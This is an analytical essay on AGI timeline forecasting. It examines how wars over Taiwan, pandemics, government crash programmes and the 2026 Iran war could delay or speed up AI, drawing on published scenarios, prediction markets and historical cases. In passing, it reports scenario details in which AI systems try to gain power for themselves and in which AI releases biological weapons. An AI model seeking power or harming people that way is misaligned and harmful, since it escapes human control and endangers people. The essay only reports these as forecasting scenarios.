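*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, recommends a long slowdown. In it, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and they verify that both sides comply. The team considers this scenario plausible enough to aim for but does not predict it. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that the plan would force AI companies to be more open and would spread power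 across more companies and countries.

The deal's ten-year delay is far longer than any in AI 2027, and it too is a response to AI. But it delays superintelligence, and AI stays very capable in the meantime. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. AI would presumably be doing most jobs by then, so the deal would delay AGI, in the usual sense, by much less than ten years.

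The legal publication Lawfare describes the method as "scenario scrutiny", testing a policy by writing out in detail how it would work. This can reveal gaps in a plan and give a rough estimate of its effect. But forecasters can't use it alone to decide how much to adjust a date, because that also depends on how likely the plan is. Someone who gave such a deal a 10% chance would move their average date for superintelligence about a year later, while someone who gave it a 1% chance would move it by about five weeks.

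### A depression and an invasion

Politics hinders AI development in other scenarios too. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, published by a forum writer within days of AI 2027, keeps most of AI 2027's technical assumptions but changes the politics. The writer did not consider this the most likely future, but offered it as proof that AI 2027 was not inevitable.

In one scenario, a trade war in 2025 leads to a second Great Depression. Many AI companies collapse, a large purchase of data centres falls through, and OpenBrain expands its computing power only fourfold in a year. China invades Taiwan in late 2026, and engineers at TSMC destroy their own factory to keep China from capturing it. With chips scarce and the public hostile to AI, the American president limits the share of chips that OpenBrain may use. By the end of 2027, AI progress has nearly stopped.

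The war also leads China to pool its resources in an all-out attempt to reach AGI first, and both countries rush to build the world's largest chip factory. But even optimistic projections put the new factories more than four years away, too late to replace the lost chips. The writer thus includes mobilization as an accelerating factor but judges it too weak to make up for the war's damage.

The disasters delay superhuman AI, which does not arrive before 2030. But a depression and the loss of TSMC barely change the date of AGI, loosely defined. By late 2026, most people in the story think AGI already exists, although the AI can do only about a day's work before its performance breaks down. In early 2027, DeepCent has a system somewhat better than its best human researcher.

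The stall also depends on a technical assumption, although the writer describes the difference from AI 2027 as mainly political. DeepCent's new system speeds up research only threefold because its copies think too much alike. In AI 2027, a system that outperforms every human AI researcher speeds up algorithmic progress about 50-fold. With a similar speedup, DeepCent's system might have reached superintelligence through better software, without new chips. The story is therefore a poor guide to what a war alone would do.

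### Sizes without probabilities

AI 2027 gives numbers for the size of many accelerating events. In early 2026, for example, stealing OpenBrain's best model would let China do research nearly 50% faster. But Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say how likely China is to succeed in stealing a model, or how likely the president is to give one company half the world's AI computing power.

AI 2027 generally doesn't give probabilities for its events, whether they delay AGI or speed it up. It doesn't state the odds of an invasion, and the committee votes 6–4 in both endings, so the margin doesn't show how likely either ending is. The writers could estimate the probability of a plot detail when asked. Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI develops.

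The group could also roughly estimate the chance of a war by counting how often one occurs in its tabletop exercises. It has run more than 30 of these, in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out the arrival of AGI. Cyberattacks happen every time, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games end in a third world war. However, players in a four-hour game may start wars more readily than real leaders. The exercises also begin in the story's April 2027, after a company has built a superhuman coder, so the group could not use them to estimate whether an earlier war would delay that coder.

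### Wars that start because of AI

The Taiwan essay criticizes most AI forecasts for assuming that a conflict with China would be largely about AI. AI 2027 fits this description well. The AI Futures Project's *Summary* lists war as one of three ways the race to superintelligence could end, along with a deal and effective surrender. A country that is falling behind might fight because it expects AI to give the winner overwhelming military power.

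The story only briefly mentions wars with other causes. When AI becomes the American government's second priority, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that the first is whatever crisis is current, perhaps an arms buildup around Taiwan or a new war in the Middle East. The crisis occupies the president but does not affect the supply of chips. In the slowdown ending, China considers war if it cannot get a mutual pause, and they add that it was "prepping to invade Taiwan anyway". They do not explore what would have happened if China had invaded a year earlier.

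Other disasters in AI 2027 follow the same pattern. The only pandemic comes from biological weapons that AI releases in 2030, in the race ending. There is no depression, and the economic crisis that officials worry about is job loss from AI.

The "optimistic" timeline is a partial exception. Its depression comes from a trade war unrelated to AI. China had always planned to take Taiwan, but it invades a year or two early because it is short of computing power. Another forum post, *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, imagines a war over Taiwan joining the wars over Ukraine and Iran. In that scenario, Russia and China cooperate against the United States, whose forces are already committed elsewhere.

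The cause of a war affects when it can start, and therefore how much it can delay AGI. Leaders will not fight over AI until it alarms them, and by then it may already have automated coding, so a war over AI can do little to delay the earlier milestones. A war over Taiwan's political status could start at any time, including the years before AI does much of the research, when a loss of chips would cause the longest delay.

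## Has anyone listed accelerants as systematically as derailments?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders named five derailments, gave each a probability, and lowered their forecast accordingly. An equally systematic list of accelerants would include discrete events that could bring AGI forward, with a probability or a size for each, and would be used to adjust the forecast. The closest lists come from scenario planners, who tabulate drivers (factors that could change the future) before they write any scenarios. They include factors that speed AI up or slow it down, but rarely attach numbers to either.

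Probability cascades leave accelerants out partly because every extra step lowers the final estimate. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had added a state crash programme as an eleventh step with a 30% chance, their estimate would have fallen from 0.4% to 0.12%, even though such a programme would make AGI more likely. They would have needed two branches instead. If AGI had a 2% chance (an invented figure) with the programme and a 0.4% chance without it, the overall chance would be 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 0.4%, or 0.88%.

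### How planners choose their drivers

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, started with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI policy, investment or research. It narrowed these to nine that were as causally independent as possible. Each of the nine either happens or doesn't, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The staff discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published after feedback from 20 experts, presents five scenarios, each with two endings.

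The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios from 2023. For the original set, officials consulted over 70 experts and chose five factors that were very important and very uncertain. Two extremes for each factor gave 32 combinations. Officials removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The update scores six factors from 1 to 5: capability, access to AI, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation.

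Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) took a simpler approach in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD. They reviewed research, interviewed nine experts and extended past trends, then described four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

All three groups declined to say how likely their scenarios are, and readers can't work out the odds by counting scenarios. The British set has two scenarios in which progress slows, two in which it continues and one in which it takes off, but this doesn't mean that a take-off has a 20% chance, because the experts voted for variety. The Centre for Future Generations dropped a combination it considered plausible because another was more useful to policymakers.

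### What could speed AI up

The three exercises contain many pairs of opposites. These are the ones most relevant to timelines:

| Driver | Could speed AI up | Could slow AI down | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers obtain at least five times as much useful text | Good text runs short | Centre for Future Generations |
| Chips | Supply no longer limits the number of AI chips | China invades or blockades Taiwan | Centre for Future Generations |
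| Governments | America and China both launch huge AI projects | At least 20 countries agree to restrict powerful AI | Centre for Future Generations |
| Technology | Quantum computing or neuroscience leads to better AI | Current designs have fundamental limits | Government Office for Science |
| AI research | AI does more and more of the work | AI gives little help, or other bottlenecks remain | Hobbs and colleagues |
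| Investment | AI quickly raises productivity and attracts money | Gains come slowly and investment weakens | Hobbs and colleagues |
| Geopolitical division | Countries invest heavily in their own AI | Developers lose access to chips, data and skilled people | Hobbs and colleagues |

Most entries in the second column are breakthroughs, trends or feedback loops of the kind that compute-centric models already include. The main discrete events are the government projects, which the planners think are unlikely to bring AGI forward.

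The Centre for Future Generations rules out any future in which America and China race but AI can't yet make AI research at least three times as fast. It reasons that governments would not treat AI as a security priority without such rapid gains. If so, a crash programme would start too late to help reach automated research, and no programme could start early and fail. But the centre doesn't fully follow this reasoning. In its arms-race scenario, a state-backed training run in 2027 noticeably improves AI's ability to do research.

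In the British take-off scenario, the leading American companies merge into a public-private partnership and China nationalises its AI industry. The Government Office for Science discusses these changes, which look like mobilization on both sides, under the topic of who controls AI. It attributes the faster progress instead to AI automating its own development, larger training runs and better algorithms.

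### Whether shocks can work both ways

The Centre for Future Generations treats a conflict over Taiwan as a shock that could slow AI or speed it up. The conflict could cut off chips and cause a global economic crisis, but it could also make an AI arms race more likely. The centre expects a global recession only to slow AI, by making it harder for developers to raise money. It does not include a pandemic among the factors it defines.

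The nine factors that generate the combinations include neither Taiwan nor a recession. The centre classed both as "upstream", meaning they matter through their effects on other factors. This is a reasonable way to keep a table short, but it leaves out the events that come from outside AI. An invasion of Taiwan appears only in the plot of the ending called Hot War.

A low score on the British scale for global cooperation doesn't indicate whether AGI will come sooner or later. The lowest score covers both rivalry to build the most powerful AI, which could speed progress up, and broken supply chains, which would slow it down. The take-off scenario scores 1 for cooperation and 5 for capability. Another scenario, Open Frontier, scores 2 for cooperation but only 1 for capability, because a conflict disrupts supply chains and progress slows after 2028.

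The Government Office for Science also suggests testing plans against unexpected shocks, and asks whether each would make particular scenarios more or less likely. The question allows for shocks in both directions, but users have to come up with most of them. The office's examples are safety checks that don't work, big technology companies falling behind, and unexpected worldwide support for safety standards.

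Hobbs and colleagues are the most even-handed in principle. They consider both the direction and size of political and economic influences uncertain, and they give investment, public attitudes and policy matching roles in the fast and slow scenarios. However, their four scenario descriptions mention no war or pandemic.

### The nearest approach to a two-sided list with numbers

Hobbs and colleagues quantified the OECD scenarios. They started from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that AI completes at least half the time, and changed how quickly that length doubles.

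| Scenario | Assumption about doubling | Coding tasks AI can complete by mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month |

The 10% and 30% apply to whole scenarios, each of which could have several causes. Progress might accelerate because of a technical breakthrough, more investment or a government policy, but Hobbs and colleagues don't divide the 10% among these causes. Readers therefore can't use it to estimate the effect of a crash programme.

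The slowest scenario, in which progress stalls, was out of date by the month it was published. Hobbs and colleagues published it in February 2026, using information available up to October 2025. By February, AI could complete 12-hour coding tasks, according to METR figures cited by the Government Office for Science. That is three times the length the scenario allows for 2030.

The Centre for Future Generations comes closer to giving individual events a size. It estimates the largest training run in each year of each scenario. Computing power for these runs initially grows between 2.5-fold a year, in the scenario where AI reaches a plateau, and 3.5-fold a year, in the take-off scenario. Growth then slows as developers run into limits on power, chips and data. The centre also adjusts the estimates for particular developments:

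- China invades Taiwan, and growth falls below its previous trend.
- A major AI accident in 2028 causes a significant slowdown.
- Companies concentrate on selling products, and growth falls below trend.
- Developers rush to build AI that can defend against AI-driven cyberattacks, and growth rises above trend in 2029.
- AI systems try to gain power for themselves, and growth rises above trend in 2031 and 2032.

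Here, named developments change a quantity that matters to timelines, in both directions. The centre's notes give the direction of each change but not its size, which readers would have to infer from the yearly estimates. The notes also give no probability for any of the developments.

The two accelerating entries are also weaker than they look. AI systems that can seize computing power are already very advanced, so they come too late to bring AGI forward. The cyberattacks lead to larger training runs, but in the same scenario they sharply limit progress in automating AI research. The centre warns that computing power and capability do not always rise together.

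The other submission to the contest Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered has a format closer to the standard, because its 28 weighted scenarios can raise or lower the estimate. But only one of those scenarios resembles an accelerant.

### Lists made for timelines

A draft book chapter, *Draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon, Intelligence Explosion*, discussed a set of "Accelerators", or reasons that AI might arrive early. One reader could not see how the draft reached its conclusion that there was a significant probability of AI this century, and asked whether the accelerators were meant to be milestones that AI had already passed. A list of accelerators doesn't help much with a forecast if readers can't tell how it affects the probability.

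The research group Convergence Analysis has published two relevant reviews. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, from 2024, compares recent forecasts. When a reader suggested considering how social and political reactions might affect timelines, its author agreed that this would be valuable but had not yet spent much time on it. *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, from 2025, describes seven scenarios of rapid progress and argues that transformative AI could plausibly arrive by 2035. It builds the scenarios from growth in computing power and AI that improves itself, which are a trend and a feedback loop rather than discrete events like a crash programme.

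No list that fully meets the standard appears in the three planning exercises, or in the models, surveys, tournaments and scenarios from Cotra's report to AI 2040. One might exist elsewhere. Military planners, for example, may have estimated how likely a rival is to start a crash programme.

### One driver, recorded in two ways

In the Centre for Future Generations' table, the entry for an AI race is 1 if the American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects and 0 if they haven't, so it doesn't measure how big the projects are. An investment of more than $10 billion by each government is enough for a 1. Hobbs and colleagues cite a projection that the five highest-spending American companies would invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026. A $10 billion project would add less than 1.5% to that, so the entry could change from 0 to 1 without any visible effect on the pace of AI. The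 entry would also be 1 for a project fifty times as large, which might bring AGI forward by years.

A probability model needs three estimates for the same driver: how likely the mobilization is, when it would start and how much it would speed up progress. In the earlier example, a mobilization that began in year 2 brought AGI forward by 16 months, from year 6 to about year 4.7. If such a mobilization has a 30% chance of happening, the average date moves about five months earlier.

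All three estimates would be guesses, so planners avoid them. This does little harm to their work, because an official who wants a policy that works with or without an AI race can test it against both futures without knowing which is more likely. Planners can also add an accelerant as easily as a delay, since each is just another row in the table. But someone who wants a date has to make the guesses, because listing factors without estimates doesn't change the forecast.

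If a forecaster publishes only a median, readers may not be able to tell whether the model includes an accelerant such as a crash programme. In this example the median stays at year 6 because there is a 70% chance that the programme never happens. With a realistic spread of dates, the median would move a little, but often by less than the average would.

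## Do wars and pandemics only delay AI progress?

The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that China could invade Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, years before the Chinese or American government takes AGI seriously. When many people expected AI to take off in 2027, there was little time for such a war to start first, so leaving it out of a forecast made more sense than it does for anyone whose median estimate is in the 2030s.

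The odds cited there came from traders on the play-money website Manifold, who put the chance of an invasion at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The writer thought the 22% figure was a bit high.

A war could slow AI down by cutting off Taiwan's chips, or speed it up if alarmed leaders started secret crash programmes. Traders on Manifold's *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* bet on which effect would be larger, and in December 2025 they put the chance that a war would make AGI arrive sooner at 18%. So little money was at stake that this is closer to a straw poll than a forecast, but hardly anyone else has given a probability for the direction of the effect.

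### The odds of a war over Taiwan

Traders have since become less worried about an early invasion. On 29 July 2026, the real-money market Polymarket implied a 13% chance of one by the end of 2027, counting even an attack on a single inhabited island, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* had fallen to 32% by May.

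The chance of an invasion in 2028 or 2029, if none has happened before then, has barely changed. It was (37 − 22) ÷ (100 − 22), or 19%, with the old odds and is (32 − 13) ÷ (100 − 13), or 22%, with the new ones. The new odds come from two markets with different definitions, so the small rise isn't meaningful, but there is no sign that the risk has fallen.

American officials similarly told Reuters that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 was increasingly unlikely (*US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline*, The Straits Times, 2026). President Xi's anti-corruption purges have left only two active members, including Xi, on a military commission that used to have seven. Chinese leaders also want to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. One official expects 2028 to become "pretty sporty" if the pro-independence party wins again. Analysts at the Estonian think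 tank ICDS (2026) doubt that China will attack in 2028, or perhaps even in 2029.

These odds probably understate the danger to chip supplies, because a blockade could stop exports without an invasion. In late 2025, Metaculus showed forecasts of a full blockade beside casens' question *Chinese Invasion of Taiwan* (2022). The 90 forecasters gave a blockade a 40% chance before 2030 and a 70% chance before 2035.

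If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, a war in 2028 would come too late to delay it. Someone who expects that milestone in 2035 has more reason to count war as a delaying factor, because most of the years when war is a serious risk come before then.

### What a war would take away

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each part of the AI supply chain is. The usual index squares each firm's percentage share of a market and adds the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Cloud computing scores 1,410. Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a working AI chip, scores 8,100 because one firm, TSMC, does about 90% of it.

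Akimitsu argues that a higher price for an input so early in the supply chain would hardly matter, because the input makes up little of the final product's cost. The danger is that supply stops altogether, as it would in a blockade of Taiwan, and developers couldn't restore it by paying more.

Factories outside Taiwan would help a little. TSMC plans six in Arizona, and one is already running with high yields, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Arizona won't be able to supply a substantial share of demand for some time. The wafers also need packaging before they can be used for AI, and TSMC does nearly all of that in Taiwan.

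The Taiwan essay's two estimates of the recovery time were 20 months and perhaps 15 years. The 15-year estimate dates from 2022, before TSMC's first Arizona factory opened, and now looks too pessimistic. The 20-month estimate looks optimistic, because TSMC announced that factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, more than four years later, in peacetime and with its own engineers.

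Samsung and Intel may be able to take over some of the work in their existing factories within 20 months, although chip designers would first have to adapt their designs to those firms' processes. Replacing most of the lost output would probably take several years. At the rates in the earlier growth-model example, a 20-month disruption delays AGI by 15 months and a four-year disruption delays it by three years, if AGI would otherwise have arrived after the disruption ended.

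China could also get what it wants without destroying anything. In the essay's scenario, a blockade or the seizure of some small islands ends in a settlement. America might agree to relax its export controls or even give China access to TSMC's technology, particularly if American leaders don't yet see AI as decisive. Chinese developers would then have more chips than before the crisis, and a forecaster who had counted a Taiwan conflict as a delay would have the direction of the effect wrong for China.

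A full war would also leave much less money for AI. Vision of Humanity reports that the Institute for Economics and Peace estimates the global loss at $10 trillion for a full war, a little under a tenth of annual world output, and $2.7 trillion for a blockade. Private investors would have good reason to cut their spending just as governments had good reason to increase theirs.

### Research in the Second World War

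The best-studied case of a war speeding up research is the American effort of 1940 to 1945. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid companies and universities to work on military problems such as radar, and on medicines such as penicillin. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat point out in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people who want to copy the wartime model usually cite the Manhattan Project, although OSRD's work was much broader.

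In a companion study, Gross and Sampat compared places and technologies that received a lot of OSRD funding with others that received little, before and after the war. Patenting surged during the war in the fields that OSRD funded. The money also helped create research hubs that kept producing inventions and jobs after the war, according to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020). The think tank ITIF notes in *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023) that the effects lasted through the 1970s.

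The five-year programme still mattered three decades later, which is good evidence against treating war purely as a delay. But a comparison between places doesn't measure how much the war sped up invention in the whole country. If engineers left an unfunded town for a funded one, the funded town would pull ahead even if the total number of inventions stayed the same.

The war also delayed some technologies. American factories stopped making television sets for civilians in 1942 and did not resume until the fighting ended, though television makers later benefited from wartime work on electronics.

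Computing is a closer parallel to AI, and the Second World War probably brought electronic computing forward. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, because it needed artillery tables faster than people could calculate them. Engineers began work in 1943 and finished in late 1945, after Japan had surrendered. Britain's Colossus machines, electronic computers built only for codebreaking, were ready sooner and helped to break German messages from early 1944.

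### Two crash programmes, and how AI differs

The US Army took charge of building an atomic bomb in 1942 and tested one in July 1945, less than seven years after chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could split. Nobody knew which method of making the fuel would work, so the Manhattan Project pursued several at once and built full-size plants before the research was finished. When copper was too scarce for its electromagnets, the Army used more than 13,000 tonnes of silver borrowed from the Treasury.

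Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, was faster still. The government announced it in May 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. Officials backed several kinds of vaccine and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before the trials had finished, so companies could start manufacturing during testing. The programme wasn't the only reason for this speed. Scientists had worked on the underlying technology for decades, and Moderna had designed its vaccine months before the programme existed. Pfizer accepted a large advance order but no government money for development.

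In both programmes, the government paid for things that a cautious company would have put off until it knew they would work. AI companies already build ahead of demand. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP in a year, or roughly $125 billion today. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) predicts that capital spending on AI will soon pass $1 trillion a year. A project of the same relative size would add perhaps an eighth to that. A panicked government could spend several times more, but it would still be adding to enormous private spending, whereas in 1942 almost nobody else was paying for atomic bombs.

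AI developers are also shorter of chips than of money. C. C. Wei, who runs TSMC, told investors that the shortage was of chips, not power, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. A crash programme started tomorrow would mostly bid for the same chips. The Army could use silver in place of copper because both conduct electricity well, but the newest processors have no comparable substitute. Older chips can do the same calculations, but they need much more power and many more machines.

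A government could still do some things that companies can't, such as merging rival laboratories, giving them first claim on chips, or waiving the permits that delay power stations and data centres. The vaccine programme saved a lot of time by overlapping steps that companies normally take one after another. AI may have similar delays in construction, but it has fewer in research, where companies already release new models every few months.

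A wartime government might not aim at AGI. Armies at war want drones, targeting and codebreaking that they can use within the year, and a programme for better drones might do very little for AGI. But general-purpose models are now good enough at hacking and intelligence analysis that the military might want them too, so military research and AGI research are more likely to overlap than they would have been in 2020.

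Rivalry can have some of these effects without a war. Lawfare describes how people now talk about AI competition in terms borrowed from the nuclear arms race, including calls for an effort like the Manhattan Project. Fears about this competition led the United States to support its own AI industry and restrict China's access to chips, so the same fears sped up American developers and slowed down Chinese ones.

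### COVID-19

The pandemic is a useful test because it was global, it disrupted the chip industry, and it came during a period of fast AI progress. Lockdowns closed universities and offices, and carmakers ran short of chips. But people stuck at home moved their work, shopping and entertainment online, which brought cloud companies more business. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from about $3 billion in the financial year ending in January 2020 to more than $10 billion two years later, although part of the increase came from buying Mellanox, a networking company.

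AI researchers were also unusually well placed to work from home, since the computers they use are generally in another building anyway. Biologists who couldn't get into their laboratories had their work disrupted much more. The worst chip shortages were of cheap, older types used in cars and appliances. AI chips come from the newest production lines, which TSMC kept running in Taiwan.

If the pandemic had seriously slowed AI down, the size of the largest training runs should have stopped growing at its usual rate. These are the public figures and outside estimates for three landmark language models:

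| Model | Date | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Published May 2020 | about 3 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | Announced October 2021 | about 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Training finished August 2022 | about 2 × 10²⁵ |

Training computation grew more than sixtyfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, in a little over two years. That is at least as fast as the four- or fivefold annual growth that had been normal since about 2010, so there was no lasting break in the trend.

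There was a lull in the first 17 months, though, when the record for language models rose only three- or fourfold, compared with about tenfold at the usual rate. The pandemic may have contributed, but GPT-3 was also unusually large for its time, so other developers would have needed a while to overtake it in any case. Companies had more than made up for the lull by the end of 2022.

This evidence suggests that COVID-19 had a small net effect on AI progress, but we can't tell whether it sped progress up or slowed it down, because the rise in demand and the disruption happened together. A pandemic that killed far more people of working age could have a very different effect, because chip factories need engineers on site and couldn't stay open by having them work from home.

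### The Iran war of 2026

America and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. Before the war, the strait carried about a fifth of the world's oil, according to MarineLink's *As Global Stockpiles Dry Up, US EIA Rises Oil Price Forecast* (2026). World Oil's *EIA boosts oil production forecast after Strait of Hormuz reopening* (2026) reported that shipping was recovering by July. Then Iran attacked more tankers, America renewed its blockade of Iranian oil, and prices rose again.

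Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, averaged $69 a barrel in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). In October 2026 it averaged $124, the highest since July 2022 when adjusted for inflation, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *EIA, petrol fiyatı tahminlerini üst üste dördüncü ayda da yükseltti*.

For AI, the price of natural gas matters more than that of oil, because power stations burn gas and rarely burn oil. The two prices moved very differently in America. EIA expected American gas to average $3.48 per million British thermal units in 2026, slightly less than the $3.53 of 2025. It also expected the American economy to grow by 2.1% in 2026, the same rate as in 2025. Most of the world's AI data centres are in America, so the energy shock had little effect on them.

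Epoch AI had predicted this in April. The United States already exported as much liquefied gas as its terminals could handle, so foreign buyers could not bid up US prices. In Europe and Asia, gas prices had risen by about 70%.

Chip factories looked more vulnerable to expensive gas, since Taiwan and South Korea get 30% to 40% of their electricity from it, but Epoch AI estimated that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production. TSMC's electricity bill in 2024 was roughly $3 billion, less than 3% of its revenue. The Gulf also supplies about a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers use for cooling, but they can afford to outbid almost any other buyer.

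Akimitsu's distinction between price and supply applies here. The Iran war made energy expensive for chipmakers, but they could afford it. A war over Taiwan would leave AI developers unable to buy the chips they need, even if they had the money.

Epoch AI was more concerned about investment. New data centres in Europe and Asia have thinner profit margins than chip factories, and a 10% to 20% rise in total costs could stop some of them. Iran also struck Amazon and Oracle data centres in the Gulf and threatened a much larger one under construction for OpenAI. Epoch AI thought the most important direct effect might be the loss of money from Gulf governments, which had been investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI. Even this money is small compared with what the big American technology companies spend from their own profits.

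These were predictions about investment, made six weeks into the war. The evidence since then supports them, but only indirectly. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project was more optimistic about spending on AI than he had been in December, before the war began. The group also moved its forecast dates earlier during the year. Comparing company investment before and after February would be a better test, but it still would not show what companies would have spent without the war.

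Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave severe wars a 75% chance of derailing AGI. The Iran war shows that this chance depends heavily on where the fighting is. A war can do great damage to the world economy but barely affect AI if it doesn't damage the chip factories or the American power grid.

The war's largest effect on AI could still come through Taiwan. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* notes that America moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf, and argues that a long war there would give China an opportunity. In that scenario, economic warfare bursts America's AI bubble while China's industry becomes the world's leader by 2030 or earlier. The American officials who spoke to Reuters, however, believed that China had learned from Iran and Ukraine that an invasion must succeed quickly, and that its army was not ready to do that.

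### Fewer chips and more money at the same time

A war over Taiwan would probably both reduce the supply of chips and increase government spending on AI. Whether AI research slows would then depend on who gets the remaining chips.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world makes 100 units of AI chips a year, of which 30 go to researchers and 70 serve customers. A war then cuts production by 60%, to 40 units. If everyone takes the same cut, researchers get 12 units and their work slows badly. If the government gives researchers first claim, customers get only 10 units, but researchers still get 30 and their work continues as before.

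This would last only about five months if researchers' needs doubled every year, because after that they would need more than the entire 40 units. The government could make it last longer by also taking over chips that already serve customers, but AI companies would then lose much of their revenue, and the state would have to replace it. The larger the researchers' initial share of chips, the fewer there are to divert.

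A war might cause little or no delay to AI progress in its early months, with most of the delay coming later. This makes it hard for a forecaster to give a single figure for the effect of war, since the date of a milestone could determine both whether war delays it or speeds it up, and by how much. AI could reach a milestone early if it was only a few months away when the government stepped in.

COVID-19 and the Iran war hurt carmaking, travel and shipping more than they hurt AI. The loss of Taiwan would, in one respect, hurt AI more, because AI depends on the newest chips more heavily than almost any other industry does. A car can often use a chip from an older factory in another country.

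Wars and shortages can eventually leave an industry with more capacity than it would otherwise have had. The wartime research hubs had this effect, and the chip subsidies that America passed in 2022 may too. But these gains take years to arrive. If a war began in 2028 and a government immediately ordered new chip factories, they would open in about 2032 at the pace of TSMC's first Arizona factory. That would be too late to affect a forecast of AGI in 2029, but it could matter a great deal to a forecast of 2040.
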